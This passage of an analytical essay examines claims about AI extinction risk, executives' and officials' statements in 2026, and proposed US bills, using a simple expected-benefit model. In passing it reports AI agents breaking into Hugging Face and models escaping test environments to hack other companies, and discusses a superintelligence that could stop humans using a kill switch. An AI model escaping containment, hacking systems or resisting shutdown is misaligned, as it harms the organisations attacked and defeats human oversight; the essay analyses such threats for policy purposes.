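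Other critics suspect that the statements are marketing aimed at customers and investors instead of regulators. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing" in the weeks before Anthropic sold shares. Quartz thought that Amodei's long essay of January 2026, which described an "inevitable" rite of passage, could also be read as a "positioning statement". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay as a warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. After the appeals of 30 November, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might just want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

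A claim can be true even if the speaker benefits from making it. A locksmith profits from warnings about burglary, for example, but anyone can check those warnings against crime figures. A p(doom) rests largely on the speaker's judgement and can't be checked this way, so it is reasonable to care more about the speaker's interests here than in most disputes about risk.

### Evidence that could separate fear from strategy

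A company's action is good evidence of sincere fear only if a company that was pretending would be unlikely to take it. Losing money over the action helps to show this, but the reason the company accepted the loss also matters. Anthropic lost government business in 2026 after refusing to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, but not that its leaders expect AI to kill everyone.

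Delays are more relevant. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and put off pretraining its next model by six weeks. That is a real sacrifice in a close race, although Mowshowitz calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford the delay. OpenAI's pauses that autumn were also a sacrifice. Altman also decided against selling shares to the public in 2026, saying that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision delayed a chance to raise money, but it also meant OpenAI did not have to publish its own list of risks.

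Warning about AI risk can lose a company support in government but help it hire. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes the industry's leaders as a growing political liability, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his company. Amodei, however, says that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers.

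The rules that a company asks for may be more revealing. A business that wanted only to protect its position would probably seek a single federal law that overrode state laws and protected anyone who complied with it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both provisions. He has also given outside evaluators access to Anthropic similar to that of employees, and their role includes reporting incidents. These positions are hard to explain as regulatory capture, though the legal ones will put no burden on Anthropic until Congress acts.

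The S-1 is evidence against the simplest form of the marketing theory. If Anthropic had been using the risk of extinction to excite investors, it should have emphasised that risk in the document written for them, but Mowshowitz found the discussion there brief and muted. The timing of the earliest warnings also counts against the theory. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence ten months before he had an AI company to promote, and Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed.

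Stronger evidence may come from models the companies have already built. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If a company held such a model back for a year while rivals sold similar ones, and let outsiders confirm that safety was the reason, the lost sales would be hard to explain as publicity. Internal forecasts and messages would also help, as Altman's 2015 email did, because they are not written for the public.

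## What governments and legislators have said

Governments are among the few organisations that might be able to stop people from building dangerous AI, so an official who says that nobody can is partly predicting what they and a few colleagues will choose to do. Officials rarely give numbers, though Lina Khan has given a p(doom) of 15%. Readers usually have to infer the size of the risk an official has in mind from the wording alone.

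### Six Senate hearings on AI

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of up to six lines, and grouped the passages into themes to find out which ideas about AI the witnesses and senators shared.

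Leach identified three of these "shared understandings": that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are advancing the country's values and interests by building it. Leach calls the last "AI nationalism". People who hold it tend to see strict regulation as un-American or as a gift to China.

The belief in inevitability is close to the claim that nobody can stop people from building AI. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because researchers have published the algorithms and anyone can send software around the world. His argument is good for software that already exists but much weaker for future systems, because training them takes vast numbers of chips, which nobody can send over the internet.

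Large benefits can also make a technology seem unstoppable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and called this "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". But he had signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, so he evidently thought that people could pause development for a while.

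Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, took a clear warning about extinction for one about unemployment. At the first hearing, in May 2023, he read out Sam Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare.

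By the second hearing, that July, Blumenthal thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away. He said of the proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to the gold rush in the Wild West, with everybody trying to get to the gold and very few law enforcers around.

Leach takes this to mean that Blumenthal thought a pause was impossible, but Blumenthal predicted only that people would not pause. He gave a lack of rules and enforcement as the reason, which a senator is better placed than most people to change. Leach also goes too far in writing that neither Blumenthal nor Altman was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. Altman had told the first hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed their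 own licensing system. An agency could slow a company down by refusing it a licence.

Leach objects in the conclusion that industry witnesses described AI as inevitable but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would make it stagnate. Taken at face value, these claims can't both be true. The witnesses could reply that AI is inevitable somewhere in the world but that its development in the United States is fragile. That reply is consistent, but it assumes that China would carry on alone, so anyone who makes it must defend that assumption too.

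Leach writes as a critic of the industry, as the word "(Mis)Understandings" in the title suggests. Leach treats "AI" as partly a marketing term and holds that models only copy patterns in their training data, a poor description of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Leach's main complaint is that speculation about the future distracted senators from present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage.

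Leach set out to look for ideas that reflect industry's view of the public interest, and was therefore likely to find them. Leach quotes typical passages but doesn't count how often each idea came up. Danger is not one of the three understandings, although several witnesses had come to warn about it. Leach also says the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and puts its share at "ten of sixteen participants", but 21 people testified, so ten would be slightly less than half.

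The study is good evidence that senators talked about AI as inevitable, but weaker evidence that they learned to do so from the industry. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, two hearings before Dally used the same metaphor. Senators did sometimes drop the qualifications from what witnesses told them. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet, and Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Editors did much the same to Hubinger's warning, so people seem to drop qualifications from hopes about AI as easily as from fears.

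### Borrowed warnings in Britain and Europe

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, gave a speech about AI on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He began with dangers such as terrorism, fraud and cyberattacks. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction that hundreds of experts had signed in May, and immediately added that this was not something people needed to be "losing sleep over right now".

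Sunak was unusually careful to separate the claims. He said that losing control was possible but unlikely, and that he was acting anyway because the consequences would be incredibly serious. The risk he described was large in the insurer's sense, which combines likelihood with severity, but small in the everyday sense of likelihood alone. A newspaper could fairly have reported either that the prime minister had warned of extinction or that he had told people not to worry about it.

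He said he didn't want to be alarmist. A prime minister has more reason than a researcher to worry about this, because people may take a government warning as a sign that they need to act immediately. But his reassurance told listeners very little about how worried to be in five years' time, because "right now" covers only the present and "unlikely" could mean 1% or 30%.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament six weeks earlier. She used it to argue for a global body that would assess the risks and benefits of AI, as an existing panel of scientists does for climate change. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as evidence that the idea of catastrophic AI was already influencing policy. The speech does show that the idea had reached the top of the Commission, but von der Leyen, like Sunak, was quoting other people.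 A politician who quotes experts can mention extinction without saying how likely it is, and can later attribute the claim to them.

The European Union has since adopted firmer wording. Bareis and colleagues note that Yoshua Bengio was chosen in 2024 to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The final code, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, alongside cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code doesn't give a probability either, but a company that signs it must investigate the risk and record its findings.

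The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at Sunak's summit, is weaker than either speech. Its main warning is that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. This is only a claim that harm could occur. The declaration also mentions unintended problems in controlling AI, but it doesn't mention extinction or define "catastrophic".

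Like the experts' statement, the declaration had to be acceptable to everyone who signed it. The signatories included the United States, China, and countries that cared far more about access to the technology than about losing control of it. The word "potential" therefore doesn't show that any particular government thought the risk was small. The agreement still matters because governments that disagreed about a great deal all accepted that AI could do catastrophic harm.

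### From Paris to reviews of new models

Officials can reject a safety measure without denying the danger. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues call the bill alarmist, and quote a description of the models it targeted as "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But Newsom wrote in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He objected to the bill's method, partly because it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

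Vice President JD Vance also focused on policy in his speech at a summit in Paris in February 2025, arguing against slowing down and saying little about whether a catastrophe could happen. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation might kill the industry just as it was taking off, and suggested that companies asking for rules wanted to hold back their competitors. He added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window".

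Three months later the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might be enslaved by AI that China controlled. This is the closest a senior member of the administration has come to saying that nobody can stop AI, but his doubt was about the United States pausing alone, which an agreement with China would resolve.

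Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute and said that its standards would no longer limit innovators. On his first day back in office, Trump had already revoked an order from President Biden that required companies to share safety test results before releasing new models.

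In May 2026 the administration began to consider something similar. Platformer, citing a New York Times report, described plans for a working group of officials and executives that might propose formal government reviews of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give Lutnick's renamed institute early access to theirs. The administration was responding to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials considered it a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

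Platformer called this the administration's "AI doomer moment". (The column's author disclosed being engaged to someone who works at Anthropic.) Officials had come to believe that AI could do serious damage through hacking, and that the risk was large enough to justify checking models before release. But none of those Platformer quoted expressed any fear of extinction, so "doomer" is the wrong word even in its mildest sense. Someone could support all these measures and still think that warnings about the end of humanity are nonsense.

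Bareis and colleagues make a larger error in the same direction. They call Trump's alliance with Elon Musk perhaps the most striking example of existential-risk thinking intersecting with political power, and write that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move such thinking to the centre of American policy. Vance's speech in Paris and Trump's remarks in September 2026 are hard to reconcile with this account.

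### What Trump denied in September 2026

On 10 September, two days after Hubinger's post, a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). Three days later, in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Deccan Chronicle, *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'*, 2026). On 14 September, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for a slowdown, he published six posts about AI on his social network, Truth Social.

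His remarks that month rejected several different things:

| Date | What Trump said | What he rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | He has no concerns about extinction | That the risk is large |
| 13 September | Critics are raising "things that won't happen" | That the harm has any serious chance of happening |
| 14 September | AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" | That the danger is real, and that people who warn of it are sincere |
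| 14 September | The only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president | That new rules are necessary |
| 14 September | "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" | That slowing down would be wise |

The first answer is the mildest, because a person can have no concerns about an asteroid without thinking that an impact is impossible. "Won't happen" is a firmer prediction, though it still doesn't mean "can't". The headline of the Reuters story on CP24, *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026), softened it, since an exaggerated concern usually has some basis.

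"Hoax" is the strongest word because it means a deliberate deception. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump applied it to "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad". This post comes closest to rejecting the claim that harm could occur. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reproduces another post, in which the hoax was "that AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World", with robots marching into cities. Hubinger, Coxon and Marks had not predicted that, and someone who agreed with Hubinger's "more than 10%" could also deny that AI is definitely going to destroy the world.

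Trump's posts suggest that he saw at least some danger in AI. He wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He also wrote that AI needs a strong and smart president as its guardrail, and a harmless technology would not need one. If he meant this seriously, the guardrail is temporary, because his term ends in January 2029, a little over two years into the ten years that Hubinger's estimate covers.

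Trump thought that the government had the power to restrain AI companies but saw little reason to use it. Edelson (2026), in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, quotes his claim that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies". The government had in fact temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Blumenthal had held almost the opposite view, worrying that superhuman AI was near but predicting that nobody would pause.

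Trump's main argument against slowing down was China. "Whoever wins AI — wins!" he wrote, and he told reporters on 10 September that the United States was ahead by about a year. Amodei had argued that democracies can slow down by as much as they lead, which by Trump's figure would allow a delay of up to about a year. Trump drew the opposite conclusion because he wanted to keep the lead. Which of them is right depends on how dangerous the next models are, and Trump's post about a golden goose gives no evidence about that.

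Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to distrust them or to doubt their business sense. But it is hard to reconcile with his adviser David Sacks's charge that the companies want regulation for their own benefit, because if the rules would ruin them, asking for those rules is better evidence of sincerity than of greed.

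The denials had softened slightly a week later. On 21 September, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), Trump insisted that robots would not be attacking people any time soon. "Any time soon" is Raw Story's summary, but if it is accurate, he was by then denying only a near-term danger. Later that month he agreed with President Xi to share information about the dangers of AI, which suggests he did not consider them all a hoax, though he may have been thinking of hacking and other misuse.

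### Trump's earlier remarks, and why the wording changed

Trump sounded much more worried before he returned to office. In a February 2024 interview reported by The Washington Times (2024), he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" because "there's no real solution", and added that it was "so scary". Next to these remarks, the word "hoax" looks like a complete reversal.

His example, however, was a fake video in which he appeared to promote somebody's product. He was talking about fabricated images and voices, which have nothing to do with extinction, so he could consistently call them dangerous and dismiss the idea of an AI takeover. The two statements conflict only if readers take his 2026 phrase "all other things bad" literally, so that it covers fake videos too, but a phrase in a social media post is weak evidence of what he believes about deepfakes.

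In June 2024, on a podcast hosted by Logan Paul, Trump agreed that AI was alarming and mentioned people who say that it will take over the human race. He was reporting their opinion, much as Sunak and von der Leyen had, and he also said that the country needed to be at the forefront. He did not dismiss the argument about takeover then, but two years later he called it a hoax. He has given no new evidence to explain the change.

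Political interests may partly explain Trump's response to the warnings. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) describes him as seeing the AI boom as his own achievement, including its data centres, rising share prices and lead over China. The warnings threatened all of these. Stocks had fallen as alarm spread, and opposition to data centres had become a major issue in the elections that November. Trump likened the warnings to the investigation into his links with Russia, which turned a question about technology into one about loyalty. Basu writes that Trump has favoured speeding AI up "from the start", but that leaves out how nervous he sounded in 2024.

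None of this shows that Trump was wrong about extinction, and he had some support from within the industry. On 14 September, he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed before an audience of technology executives and investors. Huang put him on speaker. They agreed that there was too much alarm about AI, and Trump promised the crowd that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang sells the chips on which the AI boom depends, so his agreement is weaker evidence than that of a scientist with nothing to gain.

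### Warnings from other officials

Many other officials took the warnings more seriously. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reported on 11 September that members of Congress and the European Commission had joined that week's calls for limits. The Commission wanted global rules before Trump met Xi. Its request implies that it thinks rules could work, but doesn't show how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. The European Union also has a reason unrelated to extinction to want global rules, since it already regulates AI and its companies would be at less of a disadvantage if everyone else did too.

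Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told Gizmodo in 2025 that the fear of losing control of AI was not science fiction, because very knowledgeable people worried that humans would be unable to control the technology and that it might control them. His language is stronger than Sunak's, but like Sunak he relied on what experts had told him and did not give a probability. The fact that many informed people are worried is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it gives less support to any particular estimate.

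The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, said on 14 September that AI posed "unprecedented risks" and called on countries and companies to act urgently. An unprecedented risk is new but can be small, though few listeners will hear it that way. Türk's call for urgent action suggests that he thought this one was large. The Security Council arranged a meeting on AI for the following week.

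That weekend Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI endangered the country because foreign powers could use it to threaten social order, and he singled out the hacking abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. RTL Today reported this alongside the fears of extinction, but Chen was worried about what people might do with AI they still control. He also called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", which is close to Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. A government that fears its rival's AI has a reason to build its own faster. If it feared losing control of any AI, it would have a reason to ask its rival to slow down as well.

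## What each claim implies for policy

To decide whether a preventive measure is worth its cost, a government needs to know how much harm the measure would prevent. A simple model gives the expected benefit:

benefit = p × L × r

Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss if it happens, and r is the share of the risk that the measure removes. The possibility claim is only that p is above zero. The magnitude claim is that p × L is large, and the unstoppability claim is that r is near zero for any measure people might try.

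Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and has a 10% chance of happening. A measure that removes 1% of that risk saves 8 million lives in expectation, which would justify an enormous expense. A measure that removes none of the risk saves nobody, however large the risk is, while one that halves a 0.1% risk saves 4 million lives in expectation. A warning that the risk is large therefore can't show by itself that any particular measure is worth taking.

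It takes a lot of confidence about r to justify doing nothing. Someone who is 90% sure that a treaty would achieve nothing, but sees a 10% chance that it would remove a tenth of the risk, should treat r as 1%. The expected saving is again 8 million lives. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". (r can also be negative. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place, the risk goes up.)

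Delaying AI could also lead to deaths by postponing cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a year's delay cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, it would save an expected 8 million lives, but more people would die than it saved if the postponed cures would have saved more than 8 million. If the delay cut the risk to 9%, it would save an expected 80 million lives, more than the roughly 60 million people who die each year from all causes. So two people who agree about the risk can still disagree about a delay if they expect researchers to achieve different amounts in the extra time.

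Growiec and Prettner weighed the benefits of AI against the risk by asking what a benevolent planner would choose for humanity. They found that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low probability of extinction, and might prefer not to develop AI if some of the risk could not be removed. The result reverses only if people's well-being at any one time can rise without limit as they get richer, since the gains from AI can then outweigh the risk of extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. That conclusion also depends on r, because the planner would pay only for research that lowers the risk.

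### How "we can't stop it" supports opposite policies

Each measure has its own r, so the two main meanings of "we can't stop it" favour opposite policies. Let b be the probability that someone builds superintelligence, and c the probability that it kills everyone if they do. If b is 50% and c is 20%, p is 10%. A ban lowers b, while research into controlling AI lowers c. If nobody can prevent superintelligence from being built, a ban has an r of zero, but researchers who halve c still remove half the risk. If nobody can control superintelligence once it is built, the research has an r of zero and only lowering b will help.

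People who think nobody can stop superintelligence from being built should prepare for it or try to build it first. American policy has been closer to the second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the Trump administration has concentrated on winning the global AI race, particularly against China, and on removing regulation it considers burdensome. It follows this policy through an action plan in July 2025, an executive order that December and recommendations to Congress in March 2026. But winning the race makes people safer only if the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can, leading is among the worst things a country could do, and the right policy is not to build superintelligence at all.

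Amodei thinks a halt to AI development has almost no chance of succeeding but careful development has a high chance, which explains why he wants rules for building AI rather than a ban.

Dave Karpf does not share the pessimism about a halt. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because profit shapes how new technologies develop and regulation changes what is profitable. This is a good reply to a company that says market pressure leaves it no choice. It is less convincing about rivalry between governments, since no regulator can change the incentives of both the United States and China.

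Nobody knows which meaning of "we can't stop it" is true, if either is, so AI developers might do better to follow rules that limit the damage if they are wrong. Saunders looks for such rules in *Principles for the AGI Race*. Some of them should help developers tell whether racing to build a dangerous technology first is the best path or "a hubristic self-delusion". For example, a company that races because it thinks its rivals will never stop could say in advance what evidence would change its mind.

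If both meanings were true, no measure would save anyone in the long run. Delay would still have value, but the model leaves it out because it counts lives and ignores how long they last. Postponing a certain extinction by ten years would give 8 billion people up to ten more years each.

### Whether possibility alone is enough

The precautionary principle is the usual argument for acting on a danger that nobody has proved. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of "full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Even this moderate version requires more than a possibility of harm. The damage must be serious or irreversible and the measures must be cost-effective, so a government still needs some idea of L and r, and at least a rough idea of p.

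Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require developers to show that a new technology is safe before they build it. Critics object that this rule could justify any precaution, however burdensome, since nobody can prove that a technology will never cause a catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that governments have to set priorities, and that they give little attention to some possible risks, such as alien invasion. The strong principle can also forbid both building AI and not building it. AI might kill everyone, but so might a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop, and knowing only that both catastrophes are possible doesn't help anyone decide which to risk.

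The possibility of harm can still justify finding out more. If a government can estimate p better at little cost, by testing models and requiring companies to report incidents, it can make a much better decision later about expensive measures. Gathering this information is less useful if the harm occurs before the results are available.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a measure with unevenly spread costs is restricting the release of open models, which anyone can download and alter. The people and companies that would have benefited from those models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that are worth taking across a wide range of risk estimates. If B is the benefit a measure brings apart from preventing extinction, and C is its cost, the measure is worth taking when:

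B + p × L × r > C

If a measure's benefits apart from reducing extinction risk (B) exceed its cost (C), people can support it without agreeing about p. For example, a hospital gains from securing its computers against hackers even if AI never threatens humanity. This test avoids the dispute about whether any p(doom) figure is reliable, but a measure can pass it and still do very little to prevent extinction. If p is 10% and the measure reduces it by a proportion r of 0.1%, the remaining risk is 9.99%. Someone who believes the higher estimates will want these measures and much more.

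For measures whose benefit depends on p, a government can at least keep C low. Lawfare quotes Amodei's advice to "intervene as surgically as possible" and notes that he reserves government action for problems that companies can't solve separately. It also reports that startups dispute whether revenue-based exemptions spare them the burden of complying, so C may be higher than legislators think.

Members of the public seem to favour precaution, especially if they think the risk is large. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. They picked proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that did the reverse. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or its effects as unpredictable, but they already held those views,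 so this difference can't show that a warning would change anyone's preference. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results may not apply to extinction. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty between the two countries.

### The bills and plans of late 2026

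By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three broad bills on the most advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table compares them with other proposals and shows what each assumes about stopping AI.

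| Proposal | Main measures | Must people be able to halt building? | Must they be able to control finished systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Only to block particular models | Yes |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Only to block particular models | Yes |
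| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three representatives | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, liability, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Enough to slow it | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Developers must be able to shut their systems down | No | Yes |
| Amodei's five principles | Testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits | Enough to slow it | Yes |
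| Senator Bernie Sanders's ban | Nobody may build superintelligence | Yes | No |
| Resilience | Preparing society to withstand harm and recover | No | Enough to limit the damage |

Every proposal assumes that r is above zero, so a committed fatalist would have no reason to support any of them. None requires a particular p(doom). In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". This means that the risk of catastrophe is large, but only that extinction is possible. The groups asked for mandatory government standards and independent audits. The risk of catastrophe is enough to justify both, so a senator who dismisses the risk of extinction could still vote for them.

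The bills' sponsors have mostly relied on recent events in the same way. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs cites models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", while her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says only that companies should show they have done their homework. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff goes further and mentions an "existential threat to humankind" that he had been hearing about for years. But licensing doesn't depend on that threat, since governments license aircraft and medicines that could never kill everyone.

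Supporting the FRONTIER Act requires the least agreement about how large the risk is. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. These measures would help show how large the risk is, so the claim that harm could occur is nearly enough to justify them. The original version also aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, but the revised version lets states set stricter rules.

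A power to block models demands more, because the regulator must be able to explain why a particular model is too dangerous. It also depends on the regulator's competence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a framework proposed by OpenAI, argues that required assessments will be effective only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's renamed AI safety institute, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. The commentary suggests that because there are only about five leading companies, the government might assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act would have the government test models directly, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations.

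The timing of regulation matters as much as its quality. A licence required only for release can't prevent harm from a model that a company is still testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies use them even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Those two powers address recursive self-improvement, the danger that worried Hubinger, so a legislator who cares only about hacking by present models has little need for them.

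Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, 15% of it would come before those measures start. But Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A rule that can't take effect before the middle of 2028 would come too late to reduce that risk, so its r is zero.

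The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability is a good deterrent when the company could pay for the harm, such as damage to a hospital network. It is a much weaker deterrent against extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, or against any disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

The Kill Switch Act depends most directly on people being able to control finished systems. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. That would be useful against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but not against a superintelligence that could stop people from using the switch. The Act might do harm if it reassured a government that such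 a superintelligence was safe to build.

### Amodei's speed limit and Sanders's ban

Amodei's five principles overlap with the SAFE AI Act. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) lists them as risk assessments whenever a company starts to train or internally use a new frontier model, mandatory outside testing, evaluators with roughly the access of employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. The government could block training as well as releases. Amodei wants the rules to bind every company, because "the defection of one company" could endanger the public. He would combine them with controls on chip exports to China, because slowing American companies reduces the risk less if Chinese companies then take the lead.

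One form of speed limit is a waiting period before a much more capable model is allowed to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic has adopted only 14. Suppose each generation of models takes 120 days to produce the next, and the full wait is added to that time. A wait of 14 days then slows progress by about 10%, 60 days by 33% and 90 days by 43%. Amodei has said Anthropic may lengthen its wait. A company that waits alone has a reason to keep the period short, which supports his case for a rule that applies to everyone.

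It is harder to measure how much of the risk a delay removes. The Straits Times also reports that delaying its next model let Anthropic move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. That is evidence that people can use even a few weeks well, though the number doesn't show how many of the problems were serious or whether fixing them made a loss of control less likely.

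Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, was much less demanding. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder. Amodei's essay six weeks later described much stronger powers. It is not yet clear which version the company will lobby Congress to pass.

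Sanders goes furthest. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants superintelligence banned. To support a ban, a person has to believe that superintelligence would be very dangerous if anyone built it, that developers are unlikely to learn to control it in time, and that governments can prevent its construction, but they don't need a high p(doom). Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely to arrive this century could favour a ban as a precaution, since companies would lose little by giving up something they probably couldn't build anyway.

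An American law would not stop every developer. If American companies account for 80% of the chance that anyone builds superintelligence, a perfectly enforced national ban would remove at most 80% of the risk, and less if foreign developers expand to take their place. That would still be a very large reduction.

These measures reduce risk only if they are adopted, and Stanciuc reported in September that senators said none of the AI bills then before them was advancing. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation they passed. However, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalise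 the government's current approach. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but the risk of hacking is enough on its own to justify auditing a company.

### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a city with spare hospital beds will lose fewer people in an epidemic, whatever caused it.

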